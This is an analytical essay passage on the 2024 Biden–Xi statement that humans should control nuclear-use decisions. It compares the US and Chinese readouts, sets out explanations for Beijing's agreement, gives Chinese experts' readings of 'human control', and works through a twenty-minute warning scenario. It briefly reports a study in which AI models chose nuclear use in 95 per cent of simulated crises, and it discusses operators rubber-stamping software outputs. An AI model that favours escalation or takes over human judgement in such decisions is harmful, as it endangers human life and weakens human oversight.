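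On the first reading, humans control the authorisation of a strike. On the second, they control "use", which could also include transmitting the order and launching the missiles. But the second commitment would be weaker in one respect, because the two sides would only be upholding a policy decision, which a government can later reverse.

Beijing's English texts support the first reading. The ministry's readout and its overview both contain the phrase "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", word for word as in the White House text. In the surrounding sentences of the overview, the American "address" becomes "deal with", "improve AI safety" becomes "make AI safer", and "consider carefully" becomes "seriously consider", as one would expect if an agreed passage had been translated into Chinese and then back into English. The nuclear sentence has no such changes, which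 suggests that the negotiators had fixed its English wording. The ministry's translators may also have copied it from the American readout. In either case, the ministry published it twice under its own name.

Another problem with the second reading is that it assumes there was an earlier decision to uphold. China had not announced a decision to keep humans in control of nuclear use, and until that summer its officials had refused to say that it would.

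The ambiguity could still matter in a dispute. A bilingual treaty normally states which versions are authentic and what happens when they differ. The two readouts have no such clause, so a Chinese official who wanted more latitude could argue from the Chinese text, but would then have to account for the ministry's own English version.

### A sentence about AI governance

The Chinese readout has no headings. It reports Xi's remarks, then Biden's, then what the two presidents said jointly. The nuclear clause comes at the end of the joint part, in the sentence on AI governance. The readout does not mention arms control or reducing nuclear risk. The American text also places the statement with AI, but gives it a separate sentence.

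The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, noted that the Chinese readout had "relegated" the line to the last sentence of its main body, and suggested that this might reflect the Chinese reluctance that Washington had spent a long time overcoming. The observation is accurate, since only a sentence on the tone of the meeting and a list of attendees follow. But the placement is weak evidence of reluctance, because Chinese readouts commonly put joint points after each leader's remarks. In the American text, the nuclear sentence is followed by one on military AI. Xinhua left out the AI sentence, so the nuclear clause was bound to come last in the paragraph.

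The same analysis noted that the Chinese version uses "I" for Xi, which is unusual and may mean that the ministry copied parts of it from his prepared remarks. The nuclear clause is not among those parts. Xi's reported remarks mention AI once, as a global challenge on which the two countries should cooperate, and never mention nuclear weapons. The readout attributes the clause to both heads of state together, which is normal for wording that officials have negotiated in advance. The Chinese text therefore does not quote Xi himself on human control of nuclear weapons.

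Among the Chinese accounts, only the short Xinhua item mentions AI in its sentence on nuclear weapons. It reports that the presidents stressed the need to maintain "human control, instead of AI," over the decision to use them. The editors presumably added the mention of AI because the item had no surrounding paragraph to make the sentence clear. The addition slightly narrows the sentence, which would otherwise also rule out an automatic launch device that contained no AI.

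Several news organisations made the same addition, and some changed more. The Public's Radio's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024), which carried the National Public Radio report, stayed closest to the original, saying the two leaders agreed that humans and not AI should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported that humans should "make decisions" on nuclear use, which replaces controlling a decision with making it. Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024) made the largest change, reporting that neither country would turn over control of nuclear weapons to AI programs. This turns a statement of what ought to happen into a promise, and extends it from the decision to the weapons. The article attributed the promise to the White House, whose readout does not contain it.

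### How each side presented the sentence

Sullivan briefed reporters in Lima after the meeting. According to the White House transcript, he called the sentence an important statement about "the intersection of artificial intelligence and nuclear doctrine". He said the readout would state it as an agreement, although the published text uses only the word "affirmed". He also said human control was a "straightforward proposition" and a good place to start, because one needs to build from basic principles.

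A reporter asked how imminent the danger was, and Sullivan replied that he did not think anyone was about to hand nuclear weapons to AI. He was concerned about the long-term risk that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to reach "a meeting of the minds on basically anything" in either field. On this account, the sentence was valuable mainly as proof that the two governments could agree on something, and was not meant to stop a particular weapon or programme.

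When another reporter asked whether his phrase "nuclear risk reduction" meant arms control, Sullivan said that arms control concerns how many weapons a country has and where it deploys them, while risk reduction covers practices that help avoid mistakes and miscalculation. The distinction mattered because China had put off arms control consultations in July. Sullivan placed the sentence under both AI safety and nuclear risk reduction, but the Chinese texts place it only under AI.

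Sullivan said he was not predicting further steps and that it was up to China whether to take any. When a reporter asked whether he had any assurance that Donald Trump, who had won the presidential election eleven days earlier, would carry out the AI agreement, Sullivan answered, "No, obviously not."

The overview, the fullest official Chinese comment that weekend, includes the nuclear sentence without explaining it. It does not mention the year of negotiation before Lima or describe how China understands human control. It devotes more space to Xi's description of the relationship as a mansion, with three principles as the dome, four red lines as the foundation and five areas of cooperation as the pillars. Dawn reported that an official Chinese summary had echoed the American point and that the foreign ministry had not immediately responded to a request.

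Chinese state media presented the meeting as being about stable US-China relations. Wenhui Bao started the readout on its front page, under a headline about bringing certainty and positive energy to the world, and the nuclear clause appeared near the end, on page two. In China Daily, *Presidents Xi, Biden emphasise stabilising Sino-US ties during Peru summit* (Zhang, Su and Chang, 2024) opened with three highlights attributed to observers: a smooth transition between American administrations, a review of what the two presidents had achieved, and the consistency of Beijing's policy. Half of Xinhua's short item concerns nuclear weapons, but its headline is only about cooperation on AI.

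## Why Beijing agreed: explanations offered since the summit

No Chinese official appears to have explained in public why Xi accepted the sentence. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs listed human control among the common understandings in its overview of the meeting, without giving a reason. *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms*, by the Reuters reporters Renshaw and Hunnicutt, attributes its account of the agreement to the White House. Sullivan, who has given the fullest account from inside the negotiation, describes why Beijing hesitated but not why it eventually agreed. The explanations offered so far are therefore inferences, and most come from outside China.

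Any explanation has to account for why China first refused and then agreed. American officials were asking for a statement before the Woodside summit of November 2023, and China was still declining in the summer of 2024. A motive that was just as strong in 2023 may explain why Beijing was willing in principle, but it can't explain the delay.

Several China specialists have written about AI and nuclear weapons, but mostly about the general problem rather than Xi's decision to agree. Before the Woodside summit, Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment told Breaking Defense (2023) that the two sides "may not be there yet" on a formal AI agreement. He was right about 2023, but his remark does not explain the 2024 agreement. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University does discuss the nuclear consensus, in remarks summarised in May 2026 by the newsletter AI Safety in China (*China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese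 experts are cautiously optimistic*). He treats it as something to build on and does not ask why Beijing agreed. In the same newsletter, his colleague Xiao Qian discusses cooperation on AI as a whole. Saalman places Lima in the history of China's positions on military AI, and a SIPRI report by Fei Su and colleagues (2025) covers nuclear-armed states in general.

Another essay, Brookings' *Chinese perspectives on strategic stability engagement with the United States*, is almost certainly by the arms control scholar Li Bin. Its author counts himself among the field's technical experts and cites Li's textbook to support this. He wrote the essay after May 2025, and it covers AI in one paragraph and a closing remark.

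### A sentence that cost little

Sullivan rejects the view that the sentence was "low-hanging fruit". Supporters of that view argue that hardly anyone wants a machine to launch nuclear weapons. A more specific version is based on the Communist Party's control of the armed forces. Saalman notes that nuclear authority rests with the Central Military Commission. A leadership that keeps warheads apart from missiles and purges the generals in charge of them would be unlikely to let software order a launch. If so, Xi promised only what the party would have insisted on anyway. This conclusion about Lima is an inference from how China commands its forces, and Saalman does not draw it herself.

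Two other facts suggest that Beijing gave up little by agreeing. First, Washington had not publicly identified any Chinese programme that the sentence would stop. Michael Sheridan, a biographer of Xi, noted in an essay for CEPA, a Washington research institute on European security, that the US Defense Intelligence Agency had published a report on foreign nuclear forces in October 2024. The report's pages on China's deterrent did not mention AI, although an unclassified report would not necessarily mention such a programme. Second, Beijing did not have to say what "human control" meant, and Saalman finds Beijing's definition still unclear.

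However, Party control was just as firm at the Woodside summit, so it cannot explain the timing. Agreeing to the sentence also had diplomatic drawbacks for Beijing, even if it required no change in the command system. Beijing had to accept an idea that came from Washington and discuss nuclear decisions with American officials while refusing to hold arms control consultations with them.

The explanation that Beijing gave up little by agreeing is more convincing if the Lima statement was less restrictive than the text China had already declined. The Blueprint for Action, which China declined to endorse in Seoul in September 2024, covered all actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision on nuclear use, and the Lima sentence does not. For a country that is building early-warning systems and studying how AI could help interpret their data, "informing" could be a real constraint. Not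 every state outside the Western alliances shared China's reluctance over the longer text. SIPRI counts four nuclear-armed states among those that endorsed it, including Pakistan, a close partner of China.

It is harder to tell whether wording also explains why the 2023 Woodside summit produced no such statement, because neither government has published the text under discussion that year. GZERO Media, citing a White House disclosure, reported that China had refused in 2024 to commit to limiting decisions on nuclear weapons to humans, which is close to the principle Xi accepted in Lima. If the White House described the refusal accurately, Beijing's objection went beyond the choice of two verbs.

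### Fear of accident or miscalculation

Chinese scholars have worried about AI and nuclear war since well before the United States asked for a commitment on human control. Saalman summarises a 2018 report by Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng for Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, which argues that AI could make war more likely even if no one let it decide on a launch. Nuclear deterrence depends on each side's ability to strike back, and they argued that AI could weaken deterrence by making retaliation less credible, even without destroying that ability. Better reconnaissance could find the mobile launchers on which China and Russia rely, and uncrewed weapons could then attack them at lower risk. Leaders who feared losing their forces would feel pressure to strike first, and an arms race could push states to deploy unsafe AI systems.

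Lu Chuanying, a Chinese specialist on cyberspace governance, wrote in 2025 that opaque AI in nuclear control systems would complicate decisions and lead people to doubt the system's judgement in an emergency. The Brookings essay reports that many Chinese scholars think AI makes accidental escalation more likely and agree that humans should be in the loop. Its author saw "no major obstacles" to a US-China consensus that only humans should decide on nuclear use. He wrote this at least six months after Lima, yet he described the consensus as still to be reached. He may have had a fuller agreement in mind, or he may not have thought that one sentence in two readouts amounted to a consensus.

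This literature shows that Chinese experts found the principle acceptable, but not that their worries influenced Xi. Scholars in this field often know little about the command system. Some also expected AI to help. Chen and Zhu thought that better reconnaissance could give leaders more credible information where trust was low, and an academic at Dalian Maritime University argued in 2022 that AI could make early warning more reliable and misjudgement less likely. A Chinese official who had read all this could have concluded that China needed more AI in its warning systems. According to American accounts, the Chinese delegation in Geneva in May 2024 treated talk of runaway AI as academic.

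Shared fear also doesn't explain the timing. The 2018 report was already five years old when Biden and Xi met at Woodside, and the defence ministry could have drawn on it two weeks later, when a journalist asked about unsupervised military AI. Shared fear probably made the sentence easier to approve once someone had decided to do so.

### Russia's influence on the choice

Sheridan links the fear to more recent events, arguing that President Vladimir Putin's talk of using tactical nuclear weapons, and his loosening of Russian nuclear doctrine, had rattled Beijing and made it readier to talk to the West. As evidence he cites Xi's response when Biden asked him in late 2022 to warn Putin against using a nuclear weapon in Ukraine. He also cites the communiqué of 16 May 2024, in which Xi and Putin repeated that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. He attributes both to Xi's fear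 of chaos, which he traces to a childhood damaged by the Cultural Revolution.

Putin's threats are only loosely connected to the Lima sentence, because a nuclear strike he ordered himself would be consistent with human control. The threats might have made Beijing want to offer some reassurance about nuclear weapons, but they did not make this the obvious one to offer. Sheridan also takes Sullivan's briefing in Lima as a sign that nuclear talks went much deeper than outsiders had guessed, but in the White House transcript Sullivan presented the sentence only as a starting point.

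Sullivan, by contrast, thinks Russia's opposition to similar language made Beijing more cautious. The two accounts are compatible, since Xi may have disliked Putin's threats and still not wanted to embarrass him. He struck a similar balance in the May 2024 communiqué, which Sheridan reads as combining the line against nuclear war with unspoken support for Russian nuclear weapons in Belarus.

The Seoul meeting complicates Sullivan's version a little. GZERO Media reported that the organisers did not invite Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine, yet China still declined to join the text. It may have declined because Moscow had been excluded. A sentence agreed with Washington alone avoided that problem, because no other country was asked to attend, vote or sign. This could help to explain why China accepted the idea in Lima and not in Seoul, but not why it did not do so at Woodside, which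 was also a bilateral meeting.

Putin announced looser rules for using nuclear weapons on 25 September 2024, between the Seoul summit on military AI and the Biden–Xi meeting in Lima. The timing is about right for this to have influenced Beijing, but nothing in the Chinese texts connects the announcement to China's agreement.

### A restraint on the United States

China has an interest in limiting American military AI. Nover (2024), in *China says no to AI-powered nukes*, wrote that the United States holds the technological edge through its chip designers and AI software companies. Chinese diplomats have warned since 2021 against seeking "absolute military advantage" through AI. On this explanation, Xi accepted a limit on China to place one on its stronger competitor.

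The problem with this explanation is that Washington had already accepted the limit, in 2022 and again in its October 2024 rules. Lawfare listed the 2022 commitment among the reasons the two sides failed to agree at Woodside. The objection is stronger for Lima, where the agreed sentence was narrower than the American rule.

The sentence also does not restrict the American programmes that Chinese specialists fear most. The Brookings essay describes an American effort, known as damage limitation, to reduce the number of Chinese weapons that could survive a first strike and reach the United States. The effort includes tracking Chinese submarines, developing space-based monitoring of mobile missiles, and building missile defences to stop whatever remains. The essay cites a 2024 study of this strategy by Li Bin and another Chinese nuclear scholar, Wu Riqiang. Chen and Zhu had likewise feared that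 AI could help the United States find launchers. A strike planned with the best AI-assisted tracking would still satisfy the sentence if the American president gave the order himself.

One version of this motive fits the timing. By 16 November Beijing knew that Donald Trump would succeed Biden, and Trump could cancel Biden's internal rules without consulting anyone. A joint statement with China would be slightly more awkward for him to drop. The worry would have been reasonable, since Saalman notes that the Trump administration put competitiveness ahead of regulation in its 2025 AI Action Plan and published no nuclear posture review that year. But a sentence in a readout does little to bind a successor, and no Chinese source describes this as the purpose.

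### Credit as a responsible power

Beijing's texts come closest to supporting this motive. According to the overview, Xi drew seven lessons from four years of relations with Biden, the last being that both countries should "step forward to shoulder the responsibilities of major countries". The theme also appeals to Chinese experts. In May 2026 the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, an influential research body in Beijing, published an essay arguing that only China and the United States have the capacity and convening power to lead the world towards governing AI effectively. The essay listed nuclear security among the areas that a loss of control over AI could affect.

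China also had a recent embarrassment to repair. After the Seoul summit, headlines such as Fortune's had presented China as refusing to keep AI away from nuclear weapons, which was unfair to the text but damaging. Two months later, Beijing reversed that coverage by agreeing to a single sentence, and GZERO Media published Nover's article under a headline about China saying no to AI-powered nukes.

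Public pressure would better explain why China did not agree in 2023, when few people outside the two governments knew it was refusing anything. The refusal became public in mid-2024, when American officials described it, and made news worldwide in September. After that, staying silent could hurt China's reputation. This is an inference from the headlines, and Chinese officials have not acknowledged it.

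Beijing did little to claim credit for the statement. It could have reached a much larger audience in Seoul, where about 60 countries adopted the Blueprint. In Lima it put the sentence at the end of a readout without explaining it, and the state press did the same. The overview does not connect the nuclear sentence to the passage on major-country responsibilities. Nover credited Biden with the outcome, calling it a "big victory". A government mainly interested in its image would probably have sought more credit, but one that did not want to appear to give in to American pressure might have acted as Beijing did.

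### Leadership on AI governance

Saalman finds that China has increasingly sought a leading role in shaping norms for AI. Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative is part of that effort, as is the resolution China took to the United Nations General Assembly in 2024. The Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI in March and the Chinese one, on helping developing countries build AI capacity, in July. Each country co-sponsored the other's resolution.

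The co-sponsorship is one of the few developments that separate 2024 from 2023. When the two presidents met at Woodside, Washington had its declaration on military AI and Beijing had Xi's initiative, and neither had endorsed the other's. By July 2024 each had publicly supported a text that the other had written. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai explained in 2026 why such exchanges matter to Chinese experts, calling for reciprocity in AI cooperation and writing that China would not accept "being folded passively" into frameworks that the United States had defined alone. The Seoul Blueprint looked like such a framework because it included a clause from a Western working paper, while a sentence issued by two presidents as equals did not, even though the idea behind it was American.

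The official accounts of Lima partly support the connection. In its English overview, the Chinese ministry mentions the two resolutions and then writes that "on this basis" the presidents affirmed the need to deal with AI risks and improve cooperation. The White House (2024) readout uses "building on" in the same place. In both texts, the nuclear commitment comes next, in a separate sentence that does not refer to the resolutions. Only the Chinese-language readout puts the resolutions and the nuclear clause in the same sentence. The headline of Xinhua's short English item mentions only AI cooperation, which suggests that Beijing at least found it convenient to present the commitment as part of its work on AI.

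Both UN resolutions, however, cover only non-military uses of AI, so they gave the two governments practice in agreeing but no wording on weapons. The timing is also a problem, since both resolutions had passed by early July and China still declined the Seoul text in September. Saalman traces the Lima sentence to the Geneva talks of May 2024, and AI Safety in China also credits those talks. But they too came before Seoul, and the participants who later spoke to the press remembered little progress. The cooperation of early 2024 may well have been necessary, but it was not enough by itself.

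The statement is also an odd way to pursue Beijing's campaign on AI governance. Beijing wants the United Nations to be the main forum for AI rules, and it emphasises development and the interests of poorer countries. Cai warned that AI governance must not become "a closed club of a few technological powers". The statement was a private bargain between the two largest such powers, on a subject of direct interest to only a handful of nuclear-armed states.

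### A departing president and his successor

The Diplomat (2024), an online magazine on Asian affairs, saw the whole meeting as preparation for Trump. It argued that initiatives launched under a lame-duck president have little value, so Xi was trying to set baselines for the next administration. The Lowy Institute similarly suggested that Xi's four "red lines", which include Taiwan, might be ground rules for Trump.

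The Chinese texts support this explanation better than any other. The ministry described the meeting as focused on managing relations "during the transition period of the US government" and said Xi was ready to work with Biden "and his successor". In the closing paragraph of the overview, it wrote four times that some element of Chinese policy "remains unchanged", then added that China was ready to engage with the incoming government. The Diplomat saw an attempt to present China as a source of stability and to prepare to blame Trump if relations worsened. Zhang and colleagues gave Chinese readers a milder version of the same message. The nuclear sentence fits that message well because it showed that two rivals could still agree on something sensible.

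In November 2023 there was no successor to address. Biden was running for a second term, and Beijing could still hope to trade its agreement for something, above all relief from American export controls. By the Lima summit, withholding agreement could no longer win anything from Biden. Sullivan told reporters there that the administration would keep the controls until the end of its term and would urge the next team to do the same.

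That does not explain why Xi agreed to the sentence when he did. If a lame duck's initiatives have little value, he could have waited for Trump and asked for more in return. Perhaps Chinese officials doubted that Trump would offer anything for it. They may also have preferred a sentence in a readout, which requires no further meetings, to a dialogue that could collapse. The Diplomat notes that the two governments planned four new regular dialogues in Trump's first term, and that all four fell apart within a year.

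The election can explain only so much, because Trump won on 5 November, eleven days before the meeting, and the negotiation had lasted more than a year. Biden's departure alone did not bring agreement, since he withdrew from the race in July and Beijing still declined in Seoul afterwards. Trump's victory may have decided whether Xi approved a sentence that officials had largely settled, but it is unlikely to have produced the sentence.

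China's refusal in Seoul narrows the possible explanations more than the Woodside summit does. The Geneva talks, both UN resolutions and Biden's withdrawal all came before that refusal, so none of them was sufficient to win Beijing's agreement. The bad headlines, Putin's new doctrine, Washington's October rules and Trump's election came after it. The setting also changed from a conference of about 100 countries to a meeting of two presidents, and the text lost the words "informing and executing". The changes in setting and wording are the easiest to connect with what Beijing had been refusing. Because they happened together, it is unclear from the public record whether Xi would have accepted the longer text in a private meeting with Biden, or the shorter one in Seoul.

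## What Chinese experts say it covers and leaves open

The most direct Chinese account of how far the Lima statement reaches is *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (2026), by Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy. It appeared on 13 May, the day President Trump arrived in Beijing for a state visit. Sun wrote that Xi and Biden had agreed on the principle that nuclear weapons are always under human control, and that this drew "a clear red line" for the military use of AI, particularly in nuclear matters. He also called a complete ban on AI in nuclear command, control and communications "unrealistic", and asked both governments to consider the possible benefits of combining AI with nuclear systems.

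Both claims can be true if the red line concerns only the order to use nuclear weapons. A government can keep software away from that order and still use it to process warning data, plan maintenance or route messages. Sun does not list the uses he would allow. He proposes that the two countries break nuclear weapon systems and conflict scenarios down into steps, identify the risks at each one, and look for "mutually acceptable red lines". He evidently thinks the two governments settled one limit in Lima and still have to negotiate the others.

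Sun would also extend the principle to more countries and more weapons. He suggests that Britain, France and Russia could adopt it, and that China and the United States could promote it together at the United Nations. Britain and France had already accepted a longer version in 2022, so only Russia's agreement would be new. Sullivan names Russia as an opponent of similar language.

The other extension is to "other strategic systems with high deterrence potential", which Sun leaves undefined and would leave to Track 2 talks (unofficial meetings of scholars, retired officials and retired officers). The phrase could include long-range conventional missiles, anti-satellite weapons or cyber weapons. The Center for AI Policy's *Biden and Xi's Statement on AI and Nuclear Is Just the Tip* (2024), published in the United States five days after Lima, gives a reason to doubt that such an extension would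 go smoothly. The Center argued that automation can be decisive in conventional combat, so a country that renounced it there would give up a military advantage. Keeping machines away from nuclear launch would sacrifice much less.

### A small group of readers

The earliest detailed Chinese treatment is *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击* (roughly, "The impact of America's AI-enabled armaments on China–US strategic stability"), which dates from spring 2025. Ding Yi, an assistant researcher at Shanghai University of Political Science and Law, and Jiang Tianjiao, an associate professor at Fudan University's Development Institute, wrote it for a Chinese-language journal. Most of the paper is about the dangers of American programmes, but near the end they propose that the two countries "jointly commit" to maintaining human control of the use of nuclear weapons. In a footnote, they cite the Chinese Foreign Ministry's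 overview of the Lima meeting and note that the leaders had already mentioned this idea.

In the footnote, about four months after Lima, two Chinese specialists who had the official text in front of them described the sentence as a proposal that had been raised, and a joint commitment as something still to be made. They also wrote of controlling "use" and omitted the word for "decision". This matches the less likely of the two readings of the Chinese clause, but they may only have been abbreviating.

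Other Chinese experts wrote about the subject that year without interpreting the sentence. In April 2025 Zhang Gaosheng of the China Institute of International Studies described several ways AI in nuclear command systems could make escalation more likely, including miscalculation and technical weaknesses. China Brief's *Experts See Risk and Reward to Integrating AI in Nuclear Weapons* summarises his article and older work by military scholars, but attributes no view of the Lima statement to any of them.

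In November 2025 Xiao Qian, also of Tsinghua's security centre, wrote a Chinese response to an essay by Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution. Xiao (2025), in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, called the understanding between Xi and Biden "a valuable precedent" because it showed that national security concerns need not prevent agreement on matters of existential importance. Xiao Qian also used the phrase "red lines", which Americans could easily misunderstand because Sun uses it for limits on weapons, while Xiao Qian means sensitive areas in which the two countries cannot cooperate. Xiao Qian urges both governments to define these areas clearly and stop enlarging them.

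Jiang returned to the subject in May 2026, in an essay for the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, a research and advocacy group in Seoul. In *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, Jiang (2026) wrote that the agreement should prevent "other people or machines from making unauthorised decisions", and so secure the national leadership's absolute control of nuclear weapons. No other Chinese expert has stated a purpose so plainly. Jiang asked both leaders to reaffirm the principle and their officials to compare what each side means by "human control", which implies that the meaning was still unsettled eighteen months after Lima.

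On 18 May, after Trump's visit, Xiao Junyong, a law professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, called for a ban on joining nuclear weapons to autonomous systems. Xiao (2026), in *Seizing the window for China-U.S. AI cooperation*, does not mention the Lima statement. A week later, three research assistants at Fudan's AI governance centre gave it one sentence in a long analysis of the visit, Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). They reported that observers had widely taken the statement as a signal that the AI dialogue could extend into "broader strategic domains", then noted that the dialogue had stalled after Trump took office. They offered no view on what the statement requires of either country.

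The few scholars who discuss the sentence directly come almost entirely from Tsinghua and Fudan, and several give it only a line or two. Comparable readings from Renmin University, Peking University, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations or the military's own universities are hard to find, although Chinese-language journals may contain some. Xiao Qian and Jiang have both taken part in a Track 2 dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and Tsinghua have run since October 2019, according to the introduction to Sisson's piece in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*. Participants in such a dialogue probably view agreements with Washington more favorably than the average Chinese strategist does. The scholars who discuss the sentence write much of their work in English for foreign readers, and none claims to speak for the Central Military Commission,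 whose interpretation would matter in a crisis.

### Narrow and broad readings of "human control"

Human control can be read narrowly, to mean that a person gives the order to use nuclear weapons, or broadly, to mean that this person must also be able to judge the evidence for the order. The 2022 Western formula comes close to the broad reading because it refers to "informing" the decision.

Ding and Jiang come closest to a Chinese definition, in a footnote on the American phrase "human in the loop". They explain it as a requirement that a human confirm any decision to launch or use nuclear weapons, so that an automated system cannot complete the decision alone. This is a low threshold, because a person could meet it by approving a result that a machine has already produced, and it is narrower than the American policy they were explaining. They did not think confirmation was enough, since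 they also recommended several layers of human supervision in every launch decision, but they listed this as a further measure for the two governments to consider.

Jiang's statement of purpose fits neither reading exactly, because he is concerned with who has authority. An officer who fired without orders would defeat that purpose just as a machine would. A leader who ordered a strike after misreading the evidence would not defeat it, because the decision would still be his. This focus suits a system that puts strict political control of the weapons before everything else. It also explains why a Chinese official could consider the sentence important and still think it has little bearing on warning software.

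Several of these writers paraphrase the statement loosely. Sun and Jiang refer to keeping nuclear weapons under human control, while Xiao Qian and the Fudan researchers keep the reference to the decision to use them. Control of the weapons sounds broader than control of the decision, since it could include storage, movement and launch. But none of the writers draws that conclusion, and the difference may be partly due to translation.

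### An illustration: a warning that leaves twenty minutes

This case is invented, with timings chosen for simplicity. A country's satellites detect what may be incoming missiles, about twenty minutes from impact, and its leader wants the option of firing before they land. Software helps at several points. The table shows what each reading of "human control" would require.

| Minutes | What happens | Narrow reading: a human gives the order | Broad reading: a human can also judge the evidence |
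|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2, warning | Satellites detect heat; software discards readings that resemble false alarms | Does not apply | Applies in part: staff need access to what the software discarded |
| 2–6, assessment | Software merges satellite and radar data and classifies the signal as an attack | Does not apply | Applies: officers must be able to check each source and reject the verdict |
| 6–10, options | Software ranks three responses; staff look them over | Does not apply | Applies in part: the leader needs the reasons for the ranking and the case for waiting |
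| 10–12, briefing | Staff reach the leader and summarise | Does not apply | Applies: the summary must include the doubts |
| 12–15, decision | The leader approves the first option | Applies, and the approval satisfies it | Applies; approval satisfies it only if the leader had a real chance to refuse |
| 15–17, transmission | An automated network sends the order | Does not apply | Does not apply |
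| 17–20, launch | Crews fire the missiles | Does not apply | Does not apply |

The narrow reading covers three of the twenty minutes, and the leader could satisfy it by pressing a button next to the first item on a list.

The assessment step shows why the broad reading matters. Suppose the software detects 99 of every 100 real attacks and wrongly flags one in every 1,000 harmless events, such as a space launch or sunlight reflected from clouds, and that only one event in 100,000 is a real attack. Among 100,000 events, the software will probably flag the one attack, along with about 100 harmless events. The chance that any flagged event is an attack is therefore about 1 per cent, even though the software classifies nearly every event correctly.

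A second sensor changes the result. If satellites and radar each have these error rates, and their mistakes are independent, both will flag only about one in a million harmless events but will still detect a real attack about 98 per cent of the time. When both raise the alarm, the chance of a real attack is about 90 per cent.

An officer who can examine the two sources separately knows whether he is looking at the 1 per cent case or the 90 per cent case, but one who receives only a merged score may not. The American two-sensor rule helps officers tell the cases apart, so its possible absence in China matters. The assumed frequency of real attacks also matters. It should be far higher during a war over Taiwan than on a quiet day, and a political leader may judge that better than a program can. Ding and Jiang make the related criticism that nuclear decision software has very little data to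 train on, so it may generalise badly and misread a tense situation.

Neither reading covers transmission of the order or the launch itself. Under both, a human could weigh all the evidence and give the order, and software could still route it, time it or steer the missiles. The 2022 Western formula does cover these stages, and some Americans interpret the Lima statement as if it did too. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, cites the Biden–Xi agreement as evidence of a growing consensus that AI must never replace human judgement in the "authorization or execution" of a launch. He is probably right about the consensus, but "execution" goes beyond what Biden and Xi endorsed.

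Jiang's account of the purpose covers the transmission of orders better than either reading in the table. If software in the transmission network altered an order, or sent one that nobody had given, the leadership would lose the absolute control he wants to secure. His account covers the earlier steps less well. A leader who approves a launch on a false alarm after three minutes has still made an authorised decision, which would not violate the principle as Jiang explains it.

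### Automation bias and the shrinking decision

Chinese experts have written more about the weakness of the leader's approval as a safeguard than about any other gap. Ding and Jiang argue that even where the United States keeps a human in the loop, the final human decision will "inevitably" depend on the machine's judgement. Their two main reasons are time and trust.

They cite a Carnegie Mellon University team that, with the American military's support, used satellites, existing networks and AI to cut decision time from about 20 minutes to 20 seconds. To keep up, commanders under such pressure may hand over part of the decision to AI. The figure comes from a 2020 trade magazine, and their article doesn't connect the work to nuclear launch, so it shows how the technology might change the pace of war in general.

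The research they collect on trust finds that people resent betrayal by other people more than failure by a machine. People also accept a system's output without checking it, and assume that an old system's safety checks have carried over to its replacement when often nobody has transferred them. The strongest example they give is Lavender, an Israeli system that identifies suspected targets in Gaza. Its operators told journalists that they contributed almost nothing except approval and treated its output as if it were a human decision.

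Lavender is an imperfect comparison, because its operators were handling many targets in a conventional war, and a head of state deciding on a nuclear strike would presumably feel the weight of the decision more. But the leader would also have less practice and less time, and would depend on staff who may have deferred to the software. The software could also bias the decision when it ranks the options. Jiang cites a King's College London study in which advanced AI models tended to choose nuclear use in 95 per cent of simulated crises. General AI models in a simulation are a poor guide to purpose-built planning software, but if that software did favour escalation, a leader choosing from its list would be pushed the same way.

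In a passage on using intelligent technology to strengthen Chinese forces, Ding and Jiang also recommend that China improve its own warning and command systems. They argue that better systems would allow more time for a decision and reduce misjudgement. They do not explain why the same technology would make American decisions hastier and Chinese ones calmer. Both effects are possible, since software that finishes its assessment in one minute instead of four can give the leader three more minutes to decide, or let the military plan for a faster war. The outcome depends on procedures that the Lima sentence does not mention.

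A country prepared to wait would face little time pressure. Jiang reports that some Chinese experts see no first use as the root solution, because a state that will only retaliate needs a simpler command system and can decide more slowly. This argument works well for a force that can survive a first strike and whose leaders will wait for one to land before retaliating, but it is weaker for a force that intends to launch on warning. China's no-first-use pledge does not clearly rule out launch on warning. Ding and Jiang seem to recognise the problem, since they suggest that China encourage all nuclear-armed states to give up the practice, but they do not discuss the evidence that China may be adopting it.

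### Authority given in advance

In the illustration, a leader decides during the crisis, but he could also decide beforehand. China's alert procedure, as outside analysts reconstruct it, already gives some base commanders launch authority before the order to fire. A human still acts at each stage, so this is consistent with the narrow reading and would not raise Jiang's concern about unauthorised decisions.

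The statement is harder to apply to a leader who sets conditions for nuclear use in peacetime, such as the loss of contact with the capital after nuclear explosions, and lets software check whether they have been met. He could say that a human made the decision to use nuclear weapons, only earlier, and the Lima wording does not specify when the human must decide. The phrase "human control" counts against such an arrangement, because a leader who can no longer intervene has very little control, but a government that wanted such a system could still argue that the wording allows it.

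China's older and vaguer position is stricter here. The 2021 position paper called for people to be able to suspend relevant weapon systems at any time. If "relevant" includes nuclear weapons, a launch device that ran without the country's leader would not meet that requirement. China Daily's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026) shows that the defence ministry was still using the general formula in March 2026. Ding and Jiang would close the gap by putting human checks into every launch decision and limiting fully autonomous systems in the nuclear field. None of the Chinese texts discusses whether advance delegation to software would breach the Lima principle, which is surprising given how much attention they give to loss of control.

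### Missiles and strikes that are not clearly nuclear

Some missiles can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead, and sensors cannot tell which kind is on its way. In the illustration, the software might correctly classify the signal as a missile attack without identifying the warheads, and a human reviewing the same data could not identify them either. The broad reading therefore helps only if a person remembers to ask whether the warheads are nuclear. Ding and Jiang raise the general problem, warning that AI may fail to distinguish a conventional attack from one aimed at nuclear facilities, because many facilities serve both purposes.

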